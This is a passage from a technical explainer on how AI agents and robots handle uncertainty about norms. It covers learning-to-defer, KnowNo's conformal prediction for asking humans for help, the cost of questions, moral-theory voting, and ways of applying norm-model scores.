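Chow's rule has a fixed cost for deferral, although people vary in how much they know. In *learning to defer*, the program also estimates when a particular expert is likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that if all mistakes cost the same and asking is free, the best rule is to defer whenever

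P(expert is right) ≥ P(classifier's best answer is right)

Their method adds "defer" as an extra output. During training, the network learns to give a high probability to the correct label, and also to "defer" on examples where the expert was right. Because the same network learns both to classify and to defer, it can concentrate on cases that the expert finds difficult. On an image task with 2,000 training examples, the combined system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% when separate models were trained to estimate the classifier's and the expert's confidence.

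For norms, the best person to ask depends on what information the agent lacks. The neighbour can say whether the agent may take the key, while a crowdworker with the same short description could only guess. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later work on choosing among several experts, missing expert labels and controlling how much work each expert receives.

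Deferral can also change who is harmed by errors. Mozannar and Sontag tested a classifier for hateful and offensive tweets with simulated experts. The classifier wrongly flagged harmless tweets in African-American English 22.6 percentage points more often than other harmless tweets. The expert's gap was 3 points. When the system deferred according to confidence, the gap rose to 44.9 points. The researchers' own method didn't do significantly better on this measure.

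### Conformal prediction in KnowNo

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, developed KnowNo, which decides when a robot should ask for help. It uses conformal prediction to turn unreliable confidence scores into sets of options with a guaranteed error rate:

1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
2. The language model gives each option a confidence between 0 and 1.
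3. Beforehand, people label the correct option in N example scenarios. For each scenario, the program records 1 minus the confidence in the correct option.
4. The program sorts these numbers and takes the one at position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable failure rate. Call this number q.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

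With 400 scenarios and ε = 0.15, q is the 341st smallest number. If q is 0.88, the robot keeps every option with a confidence of at least 0.12. A clinic robot with a confidence of 0.55 in calling the owner and 0.30 in taking the key would keep both options and ask. If those confidences were 0.90 and 0.06, it would keep only the first option and call the owner.

The set contains the correct option with probability at least 1 − ε, even if the language model's confidence is badly calibrated. Ren and colleagues tighten the limit slightly so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the example sets they might have drawn. For plans with several steps, they use the lowest confidence in any correct step, so the guarantee covers the whole plan.

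The test used a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, only some of which were in the prompt. The comparison method adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence passes a threshold, which was tuned to give the same success rate as the method being tested.

| Method | Correct plans | Steps with a question | Trials with a question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
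| KnowNo, target of 75% | 76% | 58% | 92% |
| Adding up confidence | 76% | 72% | 100% |
| Never asking | 41% | 0% | 0% |

KnowNo met its target success rate, but it asked for help in almost every trial. A poorer model makes it ask more often rather than fail more often. In a separate kitchen task, switching to GPT-3.5, whose confidence was less reliable, raised the share of cases with a question from 67% to 86%, while the success rate stayed on target.

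As with other uses of conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only if new scenarios come from the same distribution as the examples. The text must also describe the surroundings correctly, the robot must be able to carry out the chosen step, and the person must answer correctly. The guarantee applies to the average over all scenarios, so a robot could meet it while failing on most of the rare cases that involve a norm.

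In these experiments, "correct" means what the user wants, and a user in a hurry may want the robot to break the window. A norm filter would need labels and answers from someone who can judge whether the action is acceptable.

### The cost of asking and the safe default

Questions take up someone's time, and they add up over a long plan just as false alarms do. Frequent questions also make the answers less reliable, as in Anthropic's test of permission requests. Suppose the time taken by a question counts as a loss of 0.1, a miss still counts as a loss of 4, and the person never refuses a permitted action. If the person approves 5% of violations, asking about the key has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.40 × 0.05 × 4 = 0.18. If the person approves 86.4% of them, as in that test, the expected loss is 1.48, compared with 0.60 for blocking the key without asking.

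The agent also needs a default for when nobody answers. In the clinic, it could wait and call the owner again, which breaks no norm and is easy to reverse. The harm from waiting depends on how urgently the patient needs the medicine, so the engineer should include it in the calculation instead of assuming it is zero. It helps to ask before the agent sets off for the clinic, while it still has other options.

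### Disagreement between moral theories

Even if a norm model predicted everyone's judgement perfectly, it would still be unclear whose judgement the agent should follow. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) study this problem separately from classifier error in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Their agent has a degree of belief, or credence, in each moral theory and learns separate action values for each.

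The simplest approach is to weight each theory's values by the credence in that theory and add them up, but the theories may have no common scale. If one theory counts harm in units a million times smaller than another's, its numbers will dominate the sum. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore treat the choice as a vote. In *variance voting*, the program subtracts each theory's average value and divides by its standard deviation before adding the weighted values.

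They test this on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley threatens people on a track. The table shows how three options rate under each theory when ten people are on the main track. The last column is calculated for this choice alone, with a credence of 0.5 in each theory.

| Option | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Combined vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Push a large man onto the track | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
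| Divert the trolley towards two people | −2 | −1 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

The agent picks the compromise, although neither theory ranks it first. In another method, *Nash voting*, each theory learns to spend a limited budget of votes strategically. With this method, the agent facing the same problem always picks the option ranked first by the theory with the higher credence.

Variance voting has a different flaw. Adding a "doomsday" option that both theories reject can change the choice between the remaining options, because it stretches one theory's scale more than the other's. Such trade-offs are hard to avoid because, by Arrow's impossibility theorem, a deterministic voting system that always respects unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let a single voter decide everything.

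An ensemble of norm models can't replace these credences, because its spread reflects differences in training and could be zero on a question that divides society. The agent would still need classifiers to detect morally relevant events, as Ecoffet and Lehman point out.

### What each method does with a doubtful score

Suppose the five norm models disagree about the key as before but all score the call at 0.05, and the engineer uses only the mean of each set of scores.

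| Method | Treatment of the key | What happens to the disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soft penalty or deduction, λ = 6 | Loses 2.4 points | Averaged |
| Hard threshold or mask, τ = 0.5 | Allowed | Discarded |
| Budget, β = 0.2 | Uses 0.40 of the budget each time | Absorbed into the total cost |
| Reranking | Competes with the other candidates | Can trigger a question |

Soft penalties work well when noise averages out over many steps, although noisy scores for harmless actions may have slowed the agent that used soft shaping in Jiminy Cricket. A hard threshold treats the disputed score of 0.40 exactly like an agreed score of 0.01. A budget counts two actions that each have a 50% chance of being a violation the same as one certain violation and one harmless action.

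An engineer can make the first three methods more cautious by adding the standard deviation to the mean. The soft penalty for taking the key then rises to 3.8, the mask blocks that action, and the agent with a budget takes the key in 26% of runs instead of 43%.

A reranker can do the same, or it can pass the candidates to a person before the agent acts. A shield can also ask, but usually about only one proposed action. Asking is much harder during training. Asking about 1% of the steps in a full Jiminy Cricket evaluation could require 19,000 questions.
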